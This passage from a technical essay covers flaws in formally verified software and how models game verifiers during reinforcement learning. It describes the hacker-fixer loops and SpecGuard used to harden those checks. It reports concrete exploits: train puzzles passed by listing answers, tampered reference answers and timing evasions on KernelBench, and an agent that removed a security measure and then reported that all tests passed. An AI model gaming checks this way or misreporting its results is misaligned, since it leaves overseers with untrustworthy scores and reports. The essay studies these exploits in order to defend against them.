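The runtime then allocated 23 bytes, too few even for the header, and read the file as if the buffer had room for all n bytes, so the file's contents could overwrite whatever came next in memory. Overflows like this sometimes let an attacker take over a program, though Gopinathan doesn't demonstrate that. The function that supplies random bytes had the same flaw. The overflow affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a fix was pending when Gopinathan last updated the post.

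No proof covered either bug. The ZIP parser is written in Lean, so the agents could have proved theorems about it, but it had none even before Gopinathan removed the other theorems. The overflow was in C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. In Lean's logic, a byte array is a sequence of bytes that takes up no memory, so a theorem about lean-zip couldn't have exposed a mistake in allocating memory for one.

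Checking the size in the parser would have blocked both attacks through a ZIP file. The runtime would still have been unsafe for any other program that passed it an unchecked size.

### What the main theorem leaves open

In the version that Gopinathan attacked, lean-zip's main theorem covers every input x smaller than 1 GiB (2³⁰ bytes) and every compression level l. If C is the compressor and D the decompressor, it states that

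D(C(x, l)) = x.

The equation means that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, which is called a round-trip property. Nothing in the equation refers to the zlib format, although De Moura describes the result as a proof "for the full zlib format". A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. So would a pair that made the same mistake about the zlib standard and worked only with each other.

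The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produces. The compression level is an 8-bit number, so the theorem covers at most 256 compressed versions of each input. DEFLATE usually allows far more encodings of the same data, and other programs choose different ones. Most files that a decompressor receives from strangers are therefore outside the theorem, including nearly all the malformed ones an attacker would send.

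The agents also proved round trips for raw DEFLATE and gzip, but a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy those theorems too. Gopinathan lists others about Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes, and CRC32, a checksum for detecting damaged data. These constrain how parts of the real code work, but they don't show that it follows the zlib standard.

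The project relied partly on tests for that. Lean-zip passed zlib's existing test suite, which is good evidence that it can handle ordinary zlib files. De Moura says the tests confirmed "behavioral equivalence", but a finite set of tests can't establish this for every input.

A stronger specification could include the file format, as in an older project. Senjak (2018) formalized the DEFLATE standard in Coq and proved that a decompressor reverses a compressor. A formal standard makes it possible to state that a decompressor correctly reads every valid file, whichever program made it. The formal standard could contain mistakes, which is presumably why Senjak also tested it.

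Lean-zip's theorem has changed since the attack. The 1 GiB limit came from how the agents wrote the proof. To show that the decompressor always finishes, they gave it a fixed number of steps, known as fuel, which they could prove was enough for sizes up to 1 GiB. De Moura expected such limits to disappear as models improved.

A talk on May 6 still used the old theorem, but June slides on Lean's website have a new one. The caller now chooses a maximum output size, and the theorem holds for any input no larger than that. Such a limit is useful because a small malicious file can expand until it fills a computer's memory. However, the theorem guarantees only that decompression succeeds when the data fits, so a decompressor that ignored the limit would also satisfy it, as would one that changed nothing.

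### Did verification fail?

Someone who installs a verified library to open ZIP files will reasonably call it a failure if a 156-byte file crashes the program. Lean's slides state that the AI "proved the code correct", without mentioning the parser. The March README for kim-em's *lean-zip* doesn't mention the proofs. It describes the package as bindings to C compression libraries, with tar and ZIP support, and warns that an attacker with access to the same computer could interfere with archive extraction. A user could easily call unverified code without realizing it.

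Some readers objected that the post's title suggests a flaw in the proof, when the more serious bug was in the runtime. But Gopinathan concludes that the remarkable result is the lack of errors in the application code. Claude, which hadn't been told about the proofs, described the code as "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". Gopinathan compares this result with Csmith's tests of CompCert, which also found bugs only in the unproved parts.

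The favorable reading fits the evidence better, but it probably overstates what the proofs contributed. Claude's tools mainly detect crashes and misuse of memory, and Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, with or without proofs. The ZIP parser had no proofs, and even there Claude could corrupt memory only through the runtime. The round-trip theorem rules out a decompressor that silently returns the wrong data, which most of these tools wouldn't detect. The experiment may therefore be a better test of Lean as a programming language than of the proofs.

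It also had no comparison group. A good one would be an unverified compression library in Lean, attacked with the same model, tools and computing time. Testing the C version of zlib the same way would also help, but nobody seems to have published either test.

Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) comes closest to the second test. OpenAI's security model treated reading zlib's heavily reviewed code as a waste of effort and instead built fuzzers for about a dozen of the library's entry points. It discarded a crash that real programs were very unlikely to trigger, then found several more serious bugs. The most successful fuzzer reached states that arise only when the operating system can't accept data quickly enough.

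A separate audit, 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report*, lists five vulnerabilities in zlib, including a high-severity buffer overflow in an old text-output function. These results suggest that the C library has more memory errors than lean-zip's Lean code, as expected. But the C library has more features, and GPT-5.5-Cyber is a different model that worked toward a different goal, so it is unclear from these results how much of the difference is due to verification.

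### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

A mistake in compiled code can also affect a proof that uses the result of running that code. One example is the text-handling bug that Trail of Bits found with GPT-5.6 and published in September 2026.

When a proof depends on a long calculation, Lean's kernel normally works through it using the logical definition of each function, which can be slow. Lean therefore offers native evaluation, which compiles the calculation and runs it as an ordinary program. If the program returns "true", Lean adds an axiom stating that result, and the kernel accepts the axiom without repeating the calculation.

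The bug was in a function that extracts part of a string. If a program asked for one byte at a position far beyond the end of the string, the logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Trail of Bits used both answers in one proof:

1. By the logical definition, the extracted part is empty.
2. By native evaluation, the extracted part is the original string.
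3. The original string is therefore empty, which is false because it contains text.

Trail of Bits derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction, and Lean's editor showed its usual check marks. Anthropic's genuine formal proof of the theorem had taken 13 million lines.

The axiom that native evaluation added appears in the theorem's list of axioms, so a reviewer can see that the proof trusts compiled code. Comparator would reject the proof unless the user had allowed that axiom. But a legitimate proof that used native evaluation would have the same kind of entry, so the reviewer still has to decide whether to trust the calculation or ask for a proof that the kernel can check by itself.

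For a verified program, the list of axioms gives no such warning, because a theorem about a Lean program uses the logical definitions, while the computer runs the compiled code. A program that used the faulty string function could have behaved differently from what was proved, even if the proof relied only on the standard axioms. In February, de Moura had argued that a verification platform should keep code and proofs in one system, with "no translation gap". Lean uses one language for both, but the compiled string function still didn't match its logical definition.

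Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the bug about three hours after the report and the mismatch itself five days later. The bug affected stable versions up to 4.33.1.

### Attacks on operating-system kernels

The best-known verified operating-system component is seL4, a small kernel that keeps programs isolated from one another. Its developers finished the first proof of its code in 2009. The proof covers the C code itself, so the gap between a model and the deployed code is much smaller than it was for Monad. But the proof applies only to certain configurations and assumes some low-level operations work correctly.

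The clearest sign of a model-led attack on seL4 is in the *seL4 News* announcement of version 17.0.0, released after July 2026, where the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting "a number of these issues". The issues were in unverified configurations, or in parts of verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. The foundation doesn't say how many bugs Anthropic reported or how Anthropic found them. A model probably helped, because Anthropic was using Claude to search open-source software for vulnerabilities on a large scale. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects.

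The seL4 Foundation's release notes for two earlier versions describe similar bugs in more detail. *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) credits one bug to Mathieu Mirmont of the company Neutrality, and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) does not credit any of the others to a language model.

| Version | Flaw | Why the proof didn't rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0 | Faulty records of virtual processors could crash the system on x86 | Nobody had verified this configuration |
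| 16.0.0 | A cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped could crash the system on 32-bit Arm | The proof assumes that cache operations work |
| 16.0.0 | One thread could overwrite a register value belonging to another on Arm | The proof assumes that switching between threads works |
| 16.0.0 | A malicious virtual machine and its manager could run their own code inside the kernel on x86 | Nobody had verified this configuration |

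The two Arm bugs affected verified configurations. The cache bug was in every earlier version, and the foundation rated it critical. To exploit it, an attacker needed unusually broad permissions, which seL4's two standard frameworks don't give to their components. The developers found some of the other problems fixed in version 16.0.0 while extending the proofs to another configuration.

Models have also used formal specifications to attack an operating-system component that has no such proof. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026) describes an agent based on OpenAI's Codex that wrote executable specifications in C for pKVM, the part of Android that isolates virtual machines. Researchers used the specifications to look for bugs, and the agent found four previously unreported ones. Some could leak a virtual machine's memory or corrupt pKVM's own memory. The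 bugs are further evidence that a specification can help a model find bugs before anyone attempts a proof, although they don't contradict any theorem.

### Compilers

There seems to be no public report of a language model attacking CompCert, but models have attacked unverified compilers, and doing so has quickly become easier. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, from May 2026, describes how an engineer had Codex and Claude build a fuzzer for ptxas, which produces machine code for Nvidia's graphics processors. In three days the fuzzer found 40 programs that ptxas compiled incorrectly. A week later the total was about 80, though some probably shared a cause. The engineer never looked at the fuzzer's code, and the models changed it after each discovery so that it wouldn't keep finding the same bug. The engineer had expected a handful of bugs after a few weeks and credited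 the difference to a newer OpenAI model.

A similar attack on CompCert's unproved parts would now take little effort to try. Most verified software relies on ordinary compilers, so a compiler bug can undo a guarantee about the source code. For example, seL4 16.0.0 addressed a case where GCC 14.2 miscompiled a system call on RISC-V processors.

Developers can avoid trusting Lean's compiler by using a simpler tool in its place. Amazon deploys SampCert, a verified library that adds random noise to data to protect privacy. According to Lean's slides, a custom tool extracts the deployed code from the Lean version. Users then have to trust this tool and whatever compiles or runs its output.

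Another way is to prove something about the compiled code. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A compiler bug that broke one of these properties would make the proof fail. A proof of this kind that Lean's compiled runtime is memory-safe would have to account for the 64-bit sum that caused the overflow. Such a proof would still depend on an accurate description of the processor, and a memory-safe library can still return the wrong data.

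## Using attacking models to repair verifiers

In most of the attacks so far, someone asked a model to find bugs in a piece of software. Reinforcement learning can produce attacks on a verifier without anyone asking for them. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a verifier scores each attempt, and high-scoring behavior becomes more common. The verifier may be a set of tests, a program that compares answers or a proof checker. Some researchers now use attacking models to find a verifier's weaknesses before the model being trained does, and other models to fix them.

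### How training finds a flaw

In a common training method called GRPO, a model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt with score r gets an advantage of

(r − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores,

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard task and all of them fail. The model learns nothing because the scores are equal. But if one attempt happens to trigger a flaw in the verifier and scores 1, its advantage is about 2.65, and the other seven each get −0.38. Training then reinforces whatever triggered the flaw, just as it would have reinforced a correct answer.

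A model in training can learn to exploit a flaw in a verifier without understanding the flaw, intending to exploit it or seeing the verifier's code. It only has to hit the flaw often enough for training to reinforce the exploit, whereas an outsider looking for bugs has to recognize the flaw and work out how to use it. Training also makes the exploit part of the model's behavior, so nobody can remove it by deleting a file, as they could with an outsider's exploit.

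*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) demonstrated this on a small scale with deliberately faulty verifiers. One math verifier checked the first number in a response instead of the final answer. A simple search using only the verifier's scores reached an average score of 0.967, but a stricter verifier accepted only 15.4% of the same responses. The search chose among ready-made response templates, which made the flaws easier to find than they would be in real training.

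A verifier's error rate does not predict this danger well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that it matters more whether a model can learn to trigger the errors. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model's score on a math benchmark still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%. In another, the verifier wrongly rewarded a single keyword, and the model ended training with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier.

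This also happened during the development of a real benchmark. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learned during training to fool the first version of the benchmark's verifier. The developers stopped this by adding another check. Models also exploit graders that aren't used for training. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* says that models on its public leaderboard exploited loopholes, most often by finding solutions on the internet, and that such attempts now score zero.

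### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (April 2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues studied this behavior with puzzles about trains. A model reads descriptions of several trains and must find a rule for which ones go east. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that trains with a red car go east. The verifier checks only whether the answer gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so a model can also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

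To detect such shortcuts, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars but left their colors and other properties unchanged. A real rule still works on the renamed puzzle, but a list fails because it refers to trains by their old names. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original puzzle but failed on the renamed one.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|
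| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B and Olmo 3 7B | 0 each |
| Eight models without this kind of training | 0 each |

More than 90% of the shortcuts were in the harder half of the puzzles. This fits the GRPO example, in which attempts that exploit a flaw get all the credit when honest attempts fail.

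Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with automatic verifiers. The table only partly supports this. Two of the Olmo models were trained this way but took no shortcuts, and GPT-5 nano alone accounts for almost three-quarters of the shortcuts. The researchers also had to guess how OpenAI trained its models.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with a verifier that used the original puzzles and one with a verifier that used renamed puzzles. With the original puzzles, the score began to diverge from the model's real performance after about 250 steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. This was one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but the verifier was the only difference between them.

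Some models wrote the list as a rule that mentioned particular cars. The paper suggests that training may encourage models to hide their shortcuts. That is possible, but we can't tell from the answers alone whether a model was hiding anything or had just found another format that passed.

The verifier correctly checked what it was written to check, but the specification was flawed, as it was in LC0033, the vericoding task that an empty list could satisfy.

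### The attack-and-repair loop

Helff and colleagues knew about the flaw in advance and designed the stricter check themselves. Finding and fixing flaws by hand would be slow for a benchmark with hundreds of different verifiers. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) automated both steps. VeriScale had already turned wrong programs into new tests, but this system can rewrite the verifier and change the input it receives.

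It first moves grading to a separate container, a sealed-off environment that the agent can't modify. Only files on an approved list cross over. Then the loop begins:

1. A model called the hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task. It can read the verifier's code and has three attempts.
2. Another model judges whether a successful attempt was really a hack or an honest solution.
3. A model called the fixer changes the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of approved files to block the hack.
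4. The system tests the repair. A reviewing model looks for weakened checks, known honest solutions must still pass, and a new agent must be able to solve the task without seeing the verifier.
5. If the repair passes, the hacker attacks the new version. If not, the fixer tries again with the reasons for the failure.

The loop runs up to 15 times, or until the hacker runs out of successful attacks.

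The researchers used it on three benchmarks: 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, 155 automatically generated tasks from SETA, and 53 tasks from KernelBench, which involve writing faster programs for graphics processors. The smaller models GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra hardened the verifiers by attacking and repairing them. Three stronger models then attacked the hardened verifiers, with three attempts per task.

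Each cell below gives a percentage of attempts before hardening, after separation alone and after the full loop.

| Benchmark | Stronger model | Successful attacks without the verifier's code | Successful attacks with the code | Successful honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5 → 19.9 → 7.8 | 82.4 → 89.9 → 49.3 | 90.5 → 91.2 → 92.5 |
| Terminal Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 → 30.1 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 96.1 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 94.4 → 91.2 |
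| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 19.9 → 8.2 | 83.3 → 78.4 → 40.2 | 80.7 → 81.4 → 79.1 |
| KernelBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 95.6 → 96.9 → 62.9 | 95.6 → 98.7 → 96.9 |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 → 3.1 → 0.0 | 98.1 → 92.5 → 81.1 | 98.7 → 100.0 → 98.1 |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9 → 1.3 → 1.9 | 64.2 → 74.2 → 44.0 | 92.5 → 92.5 → 90.6 |
| SETA | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0 → 46.9 → 20.2 | 80.6 → 86.5 → 66.2 | 94.2 → 91.2 → 90.3 |
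| SETA | Claude Opus 5 | 90.1 → 62.8 → 35.1 | 98.9 → 95.1 → 74.2 | 95.3 → 96.3 → 90.3 |
| SETA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 → 63.2 → 27.5 | 92.9 → 86.7 → 71.8 | 92.5 → 92.5 → 84.5 |

Hardening verifiers with weaker models clearly helped against stronger models that couldn't see the verifier's code, which is the usual situation in training. On KernelBench, almost all of this improvement came from separation, which included measuring speed from outside the submitted program.

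Attackers that could read the code still succeeded in 40% to 81% of attempts. With that access, Opus 5 beat the hardened verifier at least once in three attempts on 72% of the Terminal Bench tasks, 87% of the SETA tasks and 89% of the KernelBench tasks. These per-task figures are probably more relevant to training than the success rate of a single attempt, because training can give a model far more than three attempts.

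Giving the weaker hacker the verifier's code made the finished verifiers much harder to attack. On Terminal Bench, 63.1% of Opus 5's attacks with the code succeeded, compared with 91.2% when the weaker hacker had worked without the code. Repeating the loop also helped. Opus 5's success rate with the code was 76.8% after two rounds and 67.0% after ten, and it was still falling slowly at the end. The loop cost about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task in model fees.

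### Holes the loop leaves open

A repair loop can fix only the flaws its hacker finds. On one KernelBench task, the first attacks tampered with the reference answers or copied them. Later attacks did the real computation when the verifier checked correctness but skipped it during timing. After five repairs, the hacker failed three times in a row, and the system labeled the task "robust". Opus 5 then found another attack, which moved the computation to a place the timer didn't measure.

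An earlier version of the loop shows how much a good result can depend on what the attacker knows. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reported in June that hardening reduced successful attacks on KernelBench's shared verifier to 0%, even by stronger models, but those models couldn't read the hardened code. In October, with a newer loop and mostly newer attackers, 44% to 81% of attacks on KernelBench succeeded when the attackers could read the code.

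Patching the verifier cannot fix some tasks. Zhong and colleagues mention one that asks an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover it. From inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

Zeng and colleagues didn't train a model on the repaired verifiers, so it is also unclear how much hardening helps during training. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defenses against learnable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. In one, researchers retrained AI judges to resist phrases that had fooled them. The average number of wrong answers accepted per run fell from 655 to 42, but a new search found other phrases that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward keeps working as models improve, so developers have to keep updating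 their verifiers.

### Repairs that reject honest solutions

At several stages of the June loop on KernelBench, including the last, the verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. To save time, the researchers had tested repairs there with one reference solution instead of a solving agent. The reference didn't use the standard method of submitting custom code, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method.

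The researchers had a model relax the two defenses responsible. The verifier then accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts and 92% of Claude Opus 4.7's, and still blocked all the attacks. On Terminal Bench, the share of successful honest attempts fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though a solving agent did test the repairs there. In one task about debugging a statistical model, a new test blocked agents that faked a result but also rejected honest solutions that had changed the formula being optimized.

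The October loop's extra checks seem to have reduced this problem. Opus 5's honest success rate on Terminal Bench was 91.2% with the checks and 71.2% without any of them. The checks also made the verifier slightly easier to attack. When Opus 5 had the code, its attacks succeeded 63.1% of the time with the checks and 57.5% without them. SETA lost more honest solutions, up to eight percentage points for Gemini.

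Models are also unreliable at writing repairs and judging whether they work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective, and most of the tests rejected the known correct solution. A model judged 92 pairs of tests and exploits to be successful repairs. Running the tests gave a conclusive result for 61 of these pairs, but the test accepted the correct solution and blocked the exploit in only 31 of them.

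### SpecGuard looks for impossible tasks

A task can also push an honest agent toward cheating if its tests contradict its instructions. In an example from *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), a corrupted test required the removal of a security measure that the instructions said to keep. The agent removed it and then reported that all the tests had passed.

Before an agent starts work on a task, SpecGuard, released in October 2026, tries to prove that the task's instructions and tests conflict. One model reads the instructions and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean specification. Another translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the specification to the translated tests, and Lean's kernel checks a proof that no program can satisfy both.

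For example, one task requires years to have four digits, so year 1 should appear as "0001". A corrupted test expects "001", but the specification returns "0001" for that input, so any program that follows the specification must fail the test.

The researchers corrupted the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. For comparison, they ran an ordinary AI judge that took a majority vote of five model judgments.

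| Method | Conflicts found | Proved in Lean | Wrongly cleared | Inconclusive | False alarms on intact tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | None | 39.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

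Using the same model as SpecGuard, the judge found slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard, however, often returned "inconclusive" where the judge wrongly cleared the task. This is useful if someone reviews the inconclusive cases, but holding them all back would also delay about 24% of the intact tasks. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the corrupted test concerned something the instructions never mentioned, so "inconclusive" was the right answer.

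A Lean proof that a specification and a test conflict is reliable only if both were translated into Lean accurately. An expert reviewed 60 of the proofs and judged 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. One proof reached the right verdict without comparing the specification with the test. The researchers examined 99 wrong verdicts and traced 69% of them to the step that connects the specification to the tests, and none to Lean's proof checking.

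SpecGuard did less well on naturally occurring conflicts. It found nine of the 22 that the researchers collected from GitHub, and proved eight of those nine. Of the other 13, it wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on 12.

SpecGuard also isn't designed to catch tests that are too weak. A correct program can satisfy both the instructions and a weak test, so there is no conflict to prove. LC0033's specification, for instance, accepts the empty list, but SpecGuard would have no basis for flagging it because it also accepts a correct sorting function. The attack-and-repair loop is better suited to catching weak tests.

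### From test scripts to proof checkers

According to Gupta and Joshi, an earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal argued that training with automatic verifiers effectively eliminates reward hacking, because a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. Gupta and Joshi reply that formal proofs are "no exception". Their main evidence is *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, which reported 4,833 possible defects in five sets of Lean problems and confirmed 398 of them mechanically. But these defects were in the problems and the axioms they used, not in Lean's kernel.

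Training teaches a model to exploit a flaw only if the model hits that flaw often enough, and a kernel bug that needs a carefully malformed definition is very hard to hit by accident. A weak theorem statement or a hidden proof gap is much easier to hit, so models in training will probably exploit those first. Filters against cheating in proofs already help there. But the bet on a false AI proof rests partly on the possibility that training also leads models to kernel bugs, and nobody has published a training experiment that would settle whether it does.

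Partial rewards could make exploitation easier. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) suggests that training on Dafny and Verus could reward progress such as reducing the number of unproved conditions. A model might reduce that number without getting closer to a proof.

No one seems to have published a test of the attack-and-repair loop on a proof checker, but some of the loop should carry over. Separation resembles Comparator's export step. Judging an attack on a kernel would also be simpler, because a proof of False needs little interpretation.

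Repairing the kernel would be riskier, because it is in the trusted computing base of every proof it checks. Replaying honest solutions on the patched kernel would take little time, since even Mathlib is quick to recheck. This would catch a patch that makes the kernel reject ordinary proofs, but not one that makes it accept a new false proof.
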